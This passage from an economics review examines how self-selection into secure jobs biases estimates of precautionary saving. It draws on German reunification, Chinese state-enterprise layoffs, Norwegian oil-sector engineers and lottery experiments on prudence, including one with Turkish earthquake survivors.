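Forty years in the GDR may have changed how people feel about risk. Subtracting the western gap from the eastern one removes any difference in wealth that applies equally to all East Germans, but it doesn't remove a difference in how strongly they respond to risk. If West Germans had not sorted themselves into jobs by risk preference at all, and East Germans were a fifth more risk averse, the western gap would be €937.50 and the eastern one €1,125. A researcher would wrongly conclude that sorting hides a sixth of precautionary saving in the West.

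Alberto Alesina and Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln showed in 2007 that the two regions were similar before 1945. According to Berlemann and Luik's summary of their evidence, the regions had similar incomes, similar shares of people working in industry, agriculture and commerce, and similar election results. The border between them followed the positions of the Allied armies. So the two populations probably had similar attitudes to risk before the division, and any difference in 1990 came from living under different systems. But the comparison of civil servants requires the two populations to have had the same attitudes to risk in 1990.

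Berlemann and Luik looked for lasting differences in the accounts of German savings-bank customers 16 years after reunification. East and West Germans were about equally likely to own risky assets. But West Germans more often bought shares and bonds themselves, and they held significantly more in risky assets even after controls for income and wealth. The difference was largest for people who had lived longest under communism, but it was also present among those who had been too young in 1990 to have handled money in the GDR.

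This could mean that East Germans were more risk averse, in which case the reunification study overstates self-selection. Berlemann and Luik think it more likely that the GDR weakened people's self-reliance, trust and sense of control over their lives. Someone who doesn't trust the stock market may still save as much as anyone else against unemployment. The accounts also show only what customers keep at one bank, and customers may not live where they grew up.

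Two other findings suggest that East and West Germans did not differ much in their attitudes to risk. Berlemann and Luik cite a 2015 study by Nicola Fuchs-Schündeln and Michael Haliassos in which East and West Germans with similar characteristics quickly became about equally likely to own shares. Fuchs-Schündeln's saving model also reproduced the two groups' saving rates using only differences in starting wealth, income growth, income risk and family size. Neither finding rules out a modest difference in risk aversion, and the example shows that even a modest difference would affect the estimate. But the difference would have to be large to account for all of a substantial effect.

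### Absence from work among civil servants

Böhm and Riedel used the same comparison with a different outcome, days absent from work, which they treat as a proxy for low motivation and productivity. They argue that a job for life attracts cautious people even if they have little talent or enthusiasm for the work. In the GDR, a public-sector job offered no extra security, so it should not have attracted such people.

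In the study, public employees who had chosen their occupation in West Germany reported more days of absence, relative to comparable private employees, than those who had chosen theirs in the GDR. The result held after controlling for social, economic and cultural differences between the two groups. This suggests that job security influenced who entered the western public sector. Because the comparison doesn't depend on measuring wealth, neither starting wealth nor the time needed to save can distort it.

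If eastern public employees doubted that their jobs were safe, they may have avoided calling in sick, which would produce the same pattern without self-selection. But private employees in the East had even more reason to worry, and if they also came to work when ill, the eastern gap between the sectors would widen, making the result harder to find. Absence is also a poor measure of risk aversion, since a cautious person may stay at home with a cold that a bolder colleague would ignore. Böhm and Riedel's evidence supports the claim that people choose the public sector for its security, but we can't tell from it how much those people would have saved in a riskier job.

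## China's state-enterprise layoffs and other changes in job security

The German study compared two populations, but China offers a comparison over time. In the late 1990s the state made a large group of jobs insecure while another group stayed as safe as before, and surveys recorded household wealth before and after the change. A 2018 article by He and colleagues in the Journal of Monetary Economics used this change to measure precautionary saving. In the November 2017 version, they estimate that precautionary saving accounts for about 40 percent of the financial wealth that state-enterprise households built up between 1995 and 2002. They also estimate that ignoring self-selection lowers this figure by at least 30 percent.

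### The iron rice bowl

Until the late 1970s the Chinese state assigned most urban jobs. Local governments received employment quotas from the labour ministry and shared them among schools and neighbourhood offices, which placed people in work. Workers could not look for a job themselves or leave the one they had, and a firm could dismiss only people convicted of a crime. Pay was low, but a job came with a pension and near-free housing, schooling and health care. This guarantee was known as the iron rice bowl. From 1986 state employers could interview applicants and hire them on contracts. The contracts applied only to new staff and covered 13 percent of state-sector workers by 1990.

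In the mid-1990s a job in a state enterprise was therefore about as secure as one in a government office. But around half of the state enterprises were losing money, partly because they were overstaffed and faced growing competition from private firms. In September 1997 the Communist Party decided to keep the large enterprises in strategic industries and to privatise many smaller ones or let them go bankrupt. Over 27 million state-enterprise workers lost their jobs between 1997 and 2002, equivalent to 27 percent of the enterprises' 1997 workforce. In the industrial city of Fushun the figure was 42 percent, and 33,000 of the 35,000 workers laid off by its state coal mines received no living allowance from the mines.

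Government employees kept their job security, known as the "iron rice bowl." Of the survey respondents who had been laid off before 2002, 58 percent had worked in state enterprises and only 2.3 percent in government. Government employees also went through the same housing, health care and education reforms as everyone else, so their saving gives a rough estimate of how much state-enterprise workers would have saved if their jobs had stayed safe.

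### Comparing 1995 with 2002

The data come from the Chinese Household Income Project, which interviewed different households in each year. He and colleagues used urban households whose main earner was between 25 and 55 and worked for a state enterprise or the government. There were 4,390 of these in 1995 and 3,027 in 2002. The regression is

wealth ÷ permanent income = β₀ + β₁ × (state enterprise) + β₂ × (income risk) + β₃ × log(permanent income) + (effects of other characteristics) + error

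Wealth means financial wealth, mostly bank deposits, shares and bonds. The state-enterprise variable equals 1 if the main earner works for a state enterprise and 0 for a government employee. Income risk is the logarithm of the variance of the main earner's log income over the past few years. It measures swings in pay while a person is employed, so β₁ reflects the risk of losing the job. The other characteristics include age, education, occupation, children, health insurance, home ownership, industry and province.

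He and colleagues estimated the regression separately for each year. The 1995 β₁ measures how much more wealth, in years of permanent income, state-enterprise households held when both kinds of job were safe. Subtracting it from the 2002 β₁ removes any lasting difference between the two sectors and should leave the effect of the layoffs.

By 2002, however, some workers had chosen their sector knowing the risk, so self-selection was again a problem. The survey asked people how they had obtained their current job, so He and colleagues repeated the regressions using only workers whose jobs the state had assigned. These workers made up 83 percent of the sample in 1995 and 72 percent in 2002.

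| Households | β₁ in 1995 | β₁ in 2002 | Change | Precautionary share of wealth growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | −0.047 (0.093) | 0.366 (0.194) | 0.413 | 31% (15) |
| Assigned jobs only | −0.012 (0.094) | 0.539 (0.264) | 0.551 | 44% (21) |

The numbers in brackets are standard errors. To calculate the shares, He and colleagues predicted the wealth of state-enterprise households in each year, predicted it again with β₁ set to zero, and compared the growth in the two cases. *Evidence of Precautionary Savings in China* (He, Huang and colleagues, 2018), a summary for general readers, puts the extra saving at about seven months of permanent income.

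The share for all households is 30 percent lower than the share for assigned jobs, similar to the 41 percent that He and colleagues derive from the German study. They describe 30 percent as a minimum because some self-selection probably remains among the assigned workers.

These estimates are imprecise. With a standard error of 21 points, the true share could be anywhere from about 3 to 85 percent. The evidence for selection is weaker because it rests on the difference between the two rows. The 2002 coefficients differ by 0.173. Because one sample contains the other, the standard error of that difference is roughly 0.18. He and colleagues call the downward bias significant, but it could easily have arisen by chance.

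The result also depends heavily on the control for permanent income. In 1995 both groups held financial wealth worth about 1.3 years' income. By 2002 the average was 2.14 years for state-enterprise households and 1.98 for government households, a gap of 0.16 years. The regression finds a larger gap because it adjusts for income. Richer households held more wealth relative to their income in 2002, and state-enterprise workers earned about 14 percent less than government employees. The coefficient on income implies that this difference alone would have put state-enterprise households about 0.4 years behind. But that coefficient is 2.5 with a standard error of 0.9, so the size of the adjustment is quite uncertain.

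Differences between enterprises support a precautionary explanation. Layoffs occurred mainly at smaller enterprises owned by local governments, and in 2002 β₁ was 0.769 for their workers, compared with 0.343 for workers in enterprises under the central or provincial governments. However, the two groups' coefficients also differed in 1995, so the changes from 1995 to 2002 were closer, at 0.69 for the local group and 0.50 for the other.

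The share stays between 40 and 48 percent in most of the other checks, where He and colleagues use different measures of wealth or income risk or account for whether the spouse also works for a state enterprise. It falls to 24 percent when they leave out households with no financial wealth. These checks all draw on the same two surveys, so their agreement doesn't make the estimate more precise.

### Why the 2014 draft found a smaller share

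In an August 2014 draft, He and colleagues estimated the precautionary share at 30.3 percent. They left out state-enterprise workers who expected their income to fall over the next five years, because such workers would save more even without prudence. Excluding them lowered β₁ in 2002 from 0.723 to 0.603. The 2017 version keeps these workers and controls for their expectations in a separate check.

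This explains only part of the change. Multiplying the coefficients by average permanent income gives a rough estimate of precautionary wealth, about 6,400 yuan per household in the draft and 6,500 yuan in the later version. The versions differ mainly in how much wealth there was to explain. The average financial wealth of state-enterprise households grew by about 21,500 yuan between the surveys in the draft, but by only about 15,300 yuan in the later version, because the later version reports much lower wealth for 2002. If the draft had kept the pessimistic workers, the same calculation would have given a share of about 36 percent.

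The estimate of selection bias also changed a lot. In the draft, β₁ rose by 0.288 among all households and by 0.633 among those with assigned jobs, so selection seemed to reduce the estimated rise by more than half. In the later version, selection reduces it by a quarter. Both versions suggest that the bias is downward, but its size depends on choices about data and controls that have little to do with selection.

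### Does looking only at assigned jobs remove the selection?

Job assignment was not random, because workers could signal which positions they wanted before the state decided. He and colleagues accept that their method reduces self-selection but does not eliminate it. This is probably a small problem, because jobs in the two sectors were about equally safe before 1997, just as all jobs in East Germany were.

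The same argument makes the difference between the two samples harder to explain. People who had found their own jobs by 1997 had no reason to sort by risk either. Only people who chose later or foresaw the layoffs could have sorted by risk. Assigned workers made up 72 percent of the 2002 sample, so coefficients of 0.366 for the full sample and 0.539 for assigned workers imply a coefficient of roughly zero for the rest. The two-job example predicts this when everyone sorts, but it's surprising in a group that probably includes many people who took their jobs before 1997.

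Other differences between the groups may therefore have contributed. Workers whose jobs the state had not assigned were typically younger, less educated, less skilled and lower paid. Only about 52 percent of unskilled workers had assigned jobs in 2002, compared with 81 percent of professionals and managers, so the restricted sample leaves out almost half of unskilled workers.

These differences do not obviously explain the lower coefficient, though. Among workers with assigned jobs, the 2002 coefficient was 0.942 for those under 45 and 0.292 for older ones. It was also above average for women and for less skilled or less educated workers, who were more likely to lose their jobs. If young and less skilled workers who found their own jobs had responded as strongly as similar workers with assigned jobs, including them should have raised the estimate, but it fell. On balance, this supports the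 selection explanation, although the subgroup coefficients are imprecise and some of the added workers may have earned too little to save.

### Survivors, expectations and pensions

The 2002 sample includes only people who still worked for a state enterprise or the government, after many others had lost their jobs and some had left for private firms. To make the two years comparable, He and colleagues estimated each person's probability of belonging to the 2002 sample from age, sex, education, occupation, industry and region. They gave more weight to people whose characteristics were rare in their own year's sample. With these weights, the 2002 coefficient was 0.571 and the share was 44.5 percent, almost the same as before.

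In the 2014 draft, they instead estimated which workers were most likely to lose their jobs and removed them from the 1995 sample. With the 30 percent most at risk removed, the rise in β₁ was 0.408 instead of 0.513. The draft describes this rise as still statistically significant, but the reported p-value is 0.22, which is not significant by the usual standards.

Neither method can correct for risk attitudes, because the survey didn't measure them. Even if the state assigned the jobs, workers later decided whether to stay. If the boldest left state enterprises for the private sector, those who remained were more cautious than the workers the state had placed there. In the two-job example, randomly assigned workers save an average of €1,250 in the risky job. If half of the bold workers left, the average would rise to €1,500, even though nobody was saving more. Departures like these would make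 the Chinese estimate too high, while cautious workers moving from state enterprises into government would lower it.

The layoffs also lowered expected income. In the 2002 survey, 24 percent of state-enterprise workers expected their income to fall over the next five years, compared with 11 percent of government employees. When He and colleagues added a variable for this expectation, its coefficient was practically zero and β₁ hardly changed, at 0.559. But the 2002 question did not cover the size of the expected fall, and the 1995 survey did not include the question.

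A yes-or-no answer is a weak control for expected earnings, which could have a large effect on savings. Suppose a worker expected future earnings to average 5 percent less than current pay and immediately cut spending by 5 percent of pay. If the worker then kept the job at full pay for five years, the cut would add a quarter of a year's income to savings, nearly half of the 0.551 that He and colleagues attribute to precaution.

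Pensions raise a similar problem. China was moving from pensions paid directly by the state to a system to which workers and employers contribute, and the reform went further in state enterprises than in government. When He and colleagues controlled for whether people contributed to a pension fund, β₁ in 2002 rose to 0.621. But the variable records only whether people paid in, and a government employee who paid nothing may still have expected a generous pension under the old system.

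According to the 2014 draft, the average pension of former government employees fell from 99.5 percent of pay in 1995 to 94.4 percent in 2002, while that of former state-enterprise workers fell from 74.2 to 64.3 percent. The gap between them widened by about 5 percent of pay. To make up for this, a state-enterprise worker expecting 15 years of retirement would need to save an extra 0.7 years' pay, which is more than the whole estimated effect. People in their forties would have saved only part of that by 2002, but some of the saving that looks precautionary may be for old age.

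### Uncertainty before a German election

Workers may start to worry about their income before anyone loses a job. *Policy Uncertainty and Precautionary Savings* (Giavazzi and McMahon, 2009) studies the German general election of September 1998, one of the closest since the war. In a monthly survey of about 2,000 people, more respondents than usual said they did not know how the economy would develop over the next year, although the average forecast was improving.

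The campaign was largely about unemployment and pensions. Helmut Kohl's government had passed a reform that would gradually cut pensions from 70 to 67 percent of earnings. Gerhard Schröder promised to revoke it and did so after winning. The election did not threaten civil servants' jobs or pensions, so Giavazzi and McMahon used them as the comparison group. They used the German household survey to track how each household's saving rate changed from year to year between 1995 and 2000.

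Between August 1998 and December 1999, the yearly change in the saving rate was 3 percentage points higher for households not headed by civil servants than for households headed by them. A household that would otherwise have kept saving 9.8 percent of its income would therefore be saving about 15.8 percent by 2000.

An effect this large is hard to believe. Giavazzi and McMahon report that the national saving rate rose only from just under 10 percent in the mid-1990s to 11 percent around 2000. The average household outside the civil service actually reduced its saving rate over the period, while civil servants raised theirs slightly. The estimate is positive because it measures how far each household departed from its own trend, which is hard to determine from six years of data. Civil servants, the comparison group, headed only 167 of the 1,924 households in 1998. The monthly survey doesn't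 identify civil servants, so we can't check whether uncertainty rose less among them.

Giavazzi and McMahon control for risk aversion by giving each household its own constant in the regression. This accounts for cautious people's tendency to save more, but not for differences in how strongly people respond to a change in risk. In the two-job example, suppose the variance of income in the risky job rises by 50. The bold workers who chose that job would each save another €250, and the regression would measure their response correctly. The cautious workers would each have saved another €1,000 in that job, so the average response across all workers is €625.

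The election study therefore measures how people outside the civil service responded. The whole population might have responded more strongly if it had faced the same uncertainty. Giavazzi and McMahon exclude the self-employed, which probably narrows this gap. Civil servants who worried about the election despite their secure jobs would also lower the estimate, especially if cautious people worry more.

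### Norwegian engineers and the price of oil

A better comparison would use two groups that had no reason to choose their jobs based on risk, only one of which later faced a higher risk of job loss. This is roughly what happened in Norway when the price of oil fell from about $110 to less than $50 a barrel in the second half of 2014. Juelsrud and Wold (2022), in *The importance of job loss risk for individual savings*, compared engineers with other highly educated workers in the two south-western counties that depend most on oil. Both groups lived through the same local recession and fall in house prices, so a difference in their saving should mainly reflect the difference in job risk.

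For years before 2014, engineers and the comparison group had almost identical unemployment rates, at about 1 percent. The rate among engineers then rose to nearly 7 percent, while it rose only modestly in the comparison group. Using tax records for men who kept their jobs, Juelsrud and Wold found that engineers' bank deposits had grown by about $1,300, or 3.8 percent, relative to the comparison group by the end of 2014. Unemployment had not yet risen, so the engineers were responding to the risk of losing their jobs. The increase came from engineers with less than six years at their employer, who were much more likely to be dismissed. Holdings of shares, bonds and other less liquid investments did not change.

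*The Importance of Unemployment Risk for Individual Savings* (Juelsrud and Wold, 2025) finds that a one-point increase in the unemployment rate raises safe assets by 1.3 percent. It attributes 60 to 80 percent of the increase in safe assets during the recession to unemployment risk, compared with 80 percent or more in the working paper.

Juelsrud and Wold also have a more informative way to separate risk from lower expected income than a yes-or-no question about future income. In their model, a household that expects to earn less in the distant future buys long-term investments because these pay a higher return. A household that fears losing its job next year adds to its bank account because it may need the money quickly. The engineers added only to their bank accounts, which suggests that job risk mattered more than worse career prospects. This inference depends on the model being roughly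 right about how people choose between long-term investments and bank accounts.

The earlier similarity in unemployment also largely removes the concern about self-selection, since a cautious student in 2005 had no obvious reason to think that engineering was less secure than other graduate careers. When Juelsrud and Wold instead compared engineers with highly educated government employees, who presumably cared more about security, the increase in deposits was 4.2 percent, close to the main result. As Juelsrud and Wold acknowledge, engineers may still be bolder than the general population. If so, the estimate is too low for the average worker.

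In a 2016 Spanish study, Barceló and Villanueva used regional differences in employment protection to predict who had a permanent contract. Workers do not set these rules, so the method should reduce bias from self-selection. The study found that job protection affected saving in at least some groups.

The estimated response of wealth to job risk is much smaller in Norway than in China. In 2002, Chinese state-enterprise households held an estimated one-third more wealth than they would have without the layoffs. About 5 percent of the workforce was laid off each year, so each percentage point of layoff risk went with about 6 percent more wealth, four or five times the Norwegian figure. Self-selection could explain some of this difference, because the Norwegian engineers chose their occupation, while the state assigned the Chinese workers theirs. But Norwegian unemployment insurance also replaced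 about half of the engineers' pay, while many laid-off Chinese workers lost their benefits along with their wages. The Chinese households also had up to five years to save, while the Norwegian estimate covers the first few months.

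## Lottery experiments on prudence and the stable-income control

The studies of layoffs and oil prices estimated prudence from how much households saved when their jobs became riskier. Lottery experiments measure it directly. Everyone chooses between the same gambles, so a civil servant and a trader face identical risks during the experiment. If researchers also record savings and occupations, they can check whether prudent people save more and whether they hold safer jobs. The evidence that they save more is fairly good, but the evidence that they choose safer jobs is weak, and some of it suggests that they choose riskier ones.

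### Prudence and wealth in a Dutch panel

Noussair and colleagues gave 17 lottery choices to 3,457 members of an internet panel that represents the Dutch population. Five of the choices tested for prudence in the same way as the earlier example with €90 and €60. Each participant's score was the number of prudent answers, which averaged 3.45, whereas guessing would give 2.5.

Some participants had a one in ten chance of receiving the payoff from one of their choices, about €70 on average. Others answered the same questions hypothetically, and a third group did so with amounts 150 times larger, comparable to a year's income. The average prudence scores were 3.39, 3.43 and 3.47, and the differences were not significant. Household surveys could therefore probably measure prudence without paying participants.

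Each additional prudent answer was associated with 11 to 25 percent more wealth, depending on the controls and the sample. Someone who gave five prudent answers would hold roughly 40 to 95 percent more wealth than someone who gave two. Prudent people were also more likely to have a savings account and less likely to have credit card debt. Risk aversion predicted none of these outcomes once the regression included prudence. A wealth regression that controls only for risk aversion, like Bartzsch's, may therefore omit the trait that matters more for saving.

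Part of the link between prudence and wealth probably comes from education. Highly educated people in the panel gave more prudent answers and held more wealth. University students in a separate laboratory session averaged 4.45 prudent answers, and those who did better on a short reasoning test gave more. Controlling for education and other characteristics weakened the link, and it was no longer significant among people who made their household's financial decisions.

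The link between prudence and saving was strongest among people whose finances had changed over the past year, whom Noussair and colleagues treat as having uncertain incomes. The theory predicts this, because prudence should affect saving only when there is a risk to prepare for. But a past change in finances is a crude measure of risk, since it counts a long-expected promotion as uncertainty.

Noussair and colleagues also estimated the relative prudence of a typical Dutch participant at about 1.7 to 2.2. Fagereng and colleagues' estimate for Norwegian workers was about 2, but sorting may have biased it downward. The Dutch figure covers people in every kind of job, so sorting cannot bias it in the same way. The similarity suggests that the Norwegian estimate is not much too low, although €70 gambles may be a poor guide to how people treat risks to their livelihood.

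### How job choice could hide the link

Noussair and colleagues warn that they could not control for people selecting into safe jobs, so they regard their estimates as lower bounds. To see why in the two-job model, suppose cautious workers have a risk aversion of 0.06 and bold workers 0.02, and nine in ten of each type hold the job that suits them.

| | Saving in the stable job | Saving in the risky job | Average for the type |
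|---|---|---|---|
| Cautious workers | €375 (nine in ten) | €1,500 (one in ten) | €487.50 |
| Bold workers | €125 (one in ten) | €500 (nine in ten) | €462.50 |
| Difference | €250 | €1,000 | €25 |

In either kind of job, cautious workers save three times as much as bold ones. But comparing the two types without accounting for their jobs shows a difference of only €25, because most cautious workers hold jobs that give them little reason to save. If jobs were assigned at random, the difference would be €625. Comparing people in the same kind of job reveals the link between caution and saving.

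The model also predicts that the link between prudence and saving should be strongest in the risky job. Saving depends on prudence multiplied by risk, and the variance is four times as large in the risky job, so prudence makes four times as much difference there.

### Five choices after the earthquake in Turkey

Quiroga and Tanner looked for a hidden link of this kind. Two earthquakes, of magnitude 7.8 and 7.6, struck southern Turkey and northern Syria on 6 February 2023, and the fieldwork began on 24 March. Quiroga and Tanner surveyed 602 people, 356 from the affected provinces and 246 from in and around the city of Antalya, far from the epicentres. Many of those from the affected provinces had fled to Antalya and answered the questions while waiting for free food and clothes at a distribution centre.

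Only people from the affected provinces took part in the paid experiments, and 298 of the 302 participants completed the prudence task. The task had five choices, one of which counted for payment. In the baseline choice, a coin toss gave 60 or 40 lira, and the participant decided which of these amounts came with a gamble of plus or minus 30 lira. The other choices raised the payoffs of one option by 10 or 20 lira, to test how much a participant would give up to make the prudent choice or to avoid it.

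| Choice | Payoffs of the prudent option (lira) | Payoffs of the other option (lira) | Share choosing the prudent option |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 30, 40, 40, 90 | 10, 60, 60, 70 | 70% |
| Prudent option pays 10 more on average | 40, 50, 50, 100 | 10, 60, 60, 70 | 70% |
| Prudent option pays 20 more on average | 50, 60, 60, 110 | 10, 60, 60, 70 | 74% |
| Prudent option pays 10 less on average | 30, 40, 40, 90 | 20, 70, 70, 80 | 43% |
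| Prudent option pays 20 less on average | 30, 40, 40, 90 | 30, 80, 80, 90 | 34% |

The four payoffs in each cell are equally likely. The baseline result is almost the same as in the Netherlands, where 67 to 70 percent of the panel made the prudent choice in each of the five tasks.

However, two of the Turkish choices have a right answer regardless of prudence. When the prudent option pays 20 lira more, its payoffs are at least as high as the other option's at every step from worst to best. When it pays 20 lira less, the reverse is true, and someone who takes it receives 40 lira instead of 80 half the time and gains nothing in return. Even an extremely prudent person should refuse it, but 34 percent of participants took it. When the prudent option was the better one, 26 percent turned it down. If these mistakes came from people who guessed, and so picked the better option half the time, then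 between half and two thirds of participants guessed.

Quiroga and Tanner measure prudence by the number of prudent choices a participant makes out of five. A careful participant can score at most four, because the fifth prudent choice is a mistake, so the score mixes prudence with misunderstanding. This would make a real link between prudence and saving harder to detect, and could create a false one if savers and non-savers made different mistakes. Noussair and colleagues avoided the problem because the two options in each of their prudence tasks had the same average payoff.

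### Adding the stable-income control

Quiroga and Tanner used an ordered probit, a regression for ranked outcomes, to relate the score to savings. It assumes that each person has an underlying level of prudence, which depends on their characteristics and on a random part with a standard deviation of 1. People with a higher level tend to make prudent choices more often. A coefficient of 0.5 on a characteristic means that people who have it are half a standard deviation more prudent than similar people who do not.

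The savings variable equals 1 for people who could live on their savings for the next six months. The stable-income variable equals 1 for salaried employees and retired people, and 0 for the self-employed. The other controls include age, education, gender, income before the earthquake and whether the person had left home. The regression covers 291 people.

With the two variables entered separately, savings had a coefficient of 0.248 (standard error 0.326), so there was no detectable link between savings and prudence. The coefficient on stable income was −0.258 (0.236), but it should be positive if prudent people chose stable jobs.

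Quiroga and Tanner then added an interaction, a variable that equals 1 only for people with both savings and a stable income. Its coefficient was 1.265 (0.632), while the coefficients on savings and stable income were now −0.316 (0.429) and −0.438 (0.253). With the interaction included, the savings coefficient applies only to the self-employed, and the stable-income coefficient only to people without savings. The results are easier to read as the prudence of four groups relative to self-employed people without savings.

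| | Without savings | With savings | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Self-employed | 0 | −0.316 | −0.316 |
| Stable income | −0.438 | 0.511 | 0.949 |
| Difference | −0.438 | 0.827 | 1.265 |

Savers were more prudent than non-savers by 0.949 among people with a stable income. Among the self-employed, savers were slightly less prudent, but the estimate is too imprecise to distinguish from zero. The earlier coefficient of 0.248 is roughly an average of these two differences.

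Quiroga and Tanner conclude that the results suggest self-selection, because people with stable incomes and savings are significantly more prudent than self-employed people without savings. But the coefficient of 1.265 measures how much more savings matter among people with a stable income than among the self-employed, not the gap between the two groups they compare. That gap is 0.511, and a rough calculation from the published standard errors puts its standard error between 0.4 and 0.5, so it isn't significant.

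The comparison between job types does not support self-selection either. Among people without savings, who made up almost 90 percent of the sample, those with a stable income were less prudent than the self-employed by 0.438, a difference significant at the 10 percent level. Only among savers were people with a stable income more prudent, as self-selection predicts, and that estimate is very imprecise. The affected provinces are poorer than western Turkey and salaried jobs may be hard to find there, so many of the self-employed may not have chosen their work for its risks or rewards. In that case, self-employment would be weak evidence of a person's preferences.

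The size of the effect is also uncertain. The standard errors are nearly twice as large as an ordered probit with 291 people would normally give. They look more like those of an ordered logit, whose error term has a standard deviation of about 1.8. If the figures come from a logit, the difference of 0.949 is about half a standard deviation rather than almost a whole one. The typical saver with a stable income would then be more prudent than about 72 percent of non-savers with a stable income, compared with 83 percent under a probit.

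### How the control can create a link

The model predicts that the link between prudence and savings is strongest among people with risky incomes. The Dutch results fit this, but in the Turkish study, Quiroga and Tanner found the link only among people with stable incomes.

One explanation is that self-employed people keep their reserves in inventory or equipment, so a question about savings misses those reserves. The earthquake may also have wiped out the savings of the self-employed, who could lose premises and customers.

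The control itself may also have created the link. Job type depends partly on prudence and partly on other things, such as family money. Suppose 400 people are split evenly between cautious and bold, and half of each group come from families with money. Those people have savings from their parents, and the others have none. Nobody saves as a precaution. Starting a business takes both boldness and money, so only bold people with family money become self-employed.

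| | Family money (has savings) | No family money (no savings) |
|---|---|---|
| Cautious | 100 people, all in stable jobs | 100 people, all in stable jobs |
| Bold | 100 people, all self-employed | 100 people, all in stable jobs |

In this population, half of the savers are cautious and so are half of the non-savers, so savings and prudence are unrelated. But among people in stable jobs, all of the savers are cautious, compared with half of the non-savers. Savings seem to go with prudence in this group because the bold savers have left to start businesses. Quiroga and Tanner found the same pattern, with no link overall and a strong one among people with stable incomes.

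Family money plausibly works this way, since American students with wealthier parents also tended to prepare for riskier careers. The distortion could go in the other direction if family money helped people into stable jobs, as it may in South Korea. Bold people in those jobs would then be more likely than cautious ones to have money. As a result, savers in stable jobs would look less prudent than they should, and the control would hide a real link between prudence and saving.

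Comparing people within the same kind of job therefore works only if the researcher also accounts for the other reasons people hold those jobs. Quiroga and Tanner control for income before the earthquake and for education, which should pick up some of the influence of family background. They do not control for inherited wealth or parents' occupations.

### About eighteen savers with stable incomes

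About 37 people in the paid experiments (12.3 percent) had enough savings for six months. Judging from the standard errors, roughly half of them had stable incomes. The interaction is therefore estimated from about 18 savers in each kind of work, and the result could change if a few of them had answered differently.

Quiroga and Tanner also added the interaction after finding no link with savings alone. Trying a second specification because the first shows nothing gives a researcher an extra chance of finding something by luck, so a result that just passes the 5 percent threshold is weaker evidence than it looks. They repeated the regression with different controls for the earthquake's effects, and the interaction stayed between 1.21 and 1.33. But these regressions all use the same people, so their agreement is little evidence that the result would appear in a new sample.

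Retired people count as having a stable income, although they no longer face the risk of losing a job. They have also had a working life to save for old age, so their savings are weak evidence of precaution. Older participants made more prudent choices, with a coefficient on age of about 0.022 a year. A 20-year age difference was therefore associated with as large a difference in prudence as that between stable-income and self-employed non-savers. The regression controls for age only linearly, so if prudence rises faster late in life, retired savers could account for part of the interaction. Separating retired people from employees in the regression would test this, but would also divide the 18 savers into even smaller groups.

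The timing of the savings question is also a problem. Participants reported their savings six to eight weeks after the earthquake, when some households may already have spent theirs on rent or repairs. Among the people surveyed from the affected provinces, 16 percent had savings, compared with 30 percent around Antalya. Some of this gap may predate the earthquake, and some may be due to savings that people had already spent. If people had spent their savings, the variable measures who still had money in April 2023 rather than who had saved by January.

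The earthquake may have changed people's preferences as well. Affected people scored 1.4 points higher than similar people around Antalya on an index of willingness to take risks, and the increase came from women. But affected people whose homes were completely destroyed put about 18 percentage points less of their stake into a risky investment than those whose homes had little damage. Nobody around Antalya took the prudence test, so we can't tell whether the earthquake changed prudence. If losing a home makes people both more prudent and poorer, the link between prudence and savings would be weaker after the earthquake than before.

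Leaving home was one of the few characteristics clearly associated with prudence. People who had moved away scored 0.735 higher (0.290). Quiroga and Tanner interpret moving as protection against future earthquakes, which prudent people might be more inclined to seek. But some people had no choice, and displacement may itself have affected their answers. Four in five people in the paid experiments had left their homes, so their jobs before the earthquake may have been a poor guide to the income risk they faced when they answered. Quiroga and Tanner say their findings about prudence are not causal.

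### Prudent pupils and the civil service

Asking people before they start work avoids some of these problems. In their experiment with German pupils, Schneider and Sutter asked about future careers, for example whether a pupil would like to become a civil servant. They also asked whether the pupil would have preferred a fixed payment or a tournament prize to payment per correct answer on the reasoning tests. They combined the answers into an index of preference for competitive income.

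Schneider and Sutter had pupils choose repeatedly between a sure amount and a simple coin-toss lottery, which showed the sure amount each pupil considered equal in value to each of six lotteries. The researchers fitted a utility curve to each pupil's amounts and calculated risk aversion and prudence from its shape. This method produces a continuous measure of prudence rather than a count of choices, and it gives less weight to answers that don't fit a pupil's general pattern.

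Pupils who were one standard deviation more risk averse scored 0.070 standard deviations lower on the preference for competitive income (standard error 0.023). Those who were more prudent, after removing what prudence shares with risk aversion, scored 0.054 higher (0.024). Cautious pupils therefore preferred steady pay because of their risk aversion, and prudence, if anything, reduced that preference.

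Schneider and Sutter suggest that the coefficient on prudence may be positive because prudent people prefer pay that is higher on average, which lets them build up a reserve sooner. A tournament also offers a small chance of a large prize, and prudent people dislike rare losses but not rare gains. However, the coefficient is fragile, falling to −0.003 with a simpler measure of prudence calculated directly from three of the sure amounts. Both effects are also small, and a 15-year-old's view of the civil service is only a rough guide to the job they will hold at 30.

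These results suggest that people choose jobs by risk aversion and save according to prudence, so the size of the bias depends on how closely the two traits are related. Schneider and Sutter found a correlation of 0.56 between them, more than twice the Dutch figure of 0.26, and an experiment by Sebastian Ebert and Daniel Wiesen found nearly the same correlation. But 0.56 may be somewhat too high, because Schneider and Sutter calculate both traits from the same few choices, and a careless answer can raise or lower both.

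Schneider and Sutter also provide a simpler explanation for why savings alone did not predict prudence in Turkey. Their pupils answered three questions similar to the Turkish ones, in which they chose where to place a gamble. The number of prudent answers was unrelated to how much pupils saved, with a coefficient of 0.011 (0.023), but the simpler continuous measure of prudence predicted saving in the same pupils, at 0.086 (0.036). Counting prudent choices was too crude to detect this link, so its absence in Turkey may have nothing to do with the jobs people held.

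Schneider and Sutter add that counts like these have no clear theoretical connection to the strength of prudence. Two people who each make five prudent choices could save very different amounts. The questions are also hard to follow. In an earlier experiment with Chinese children and adolescents, Timo Heinrich and Jason Shachat found that the answers to one of three such questions looked no different from random choices.

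Traits other than prudence may also affect both job choice and saving. In *Income Risk, Precautionary Saving, and Loss Aversion*, Ibanez and Schneider (2023) study 640 people on low incomes in Bogotá to test whether loss aversion, the tendency to be hurt more by a loss than pleased by an equal gain, makes people save more when their income is uncertain. People who save for this reason would presumably also avoid jobs with uncertain pay, so controlling only for prudence would leave some selection bias in the estimate.

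## Models that estimate job choice and risk preferences together

Controlling for job type can create a false link between prudence and saving, because people also choose jobs for reasons unrelated to risk. The alternative is to model the job choice too. An economist specifies how a person with given preferences would choose a job and how much they would then save or invest, and estimates the preferences that best explain both decisions.

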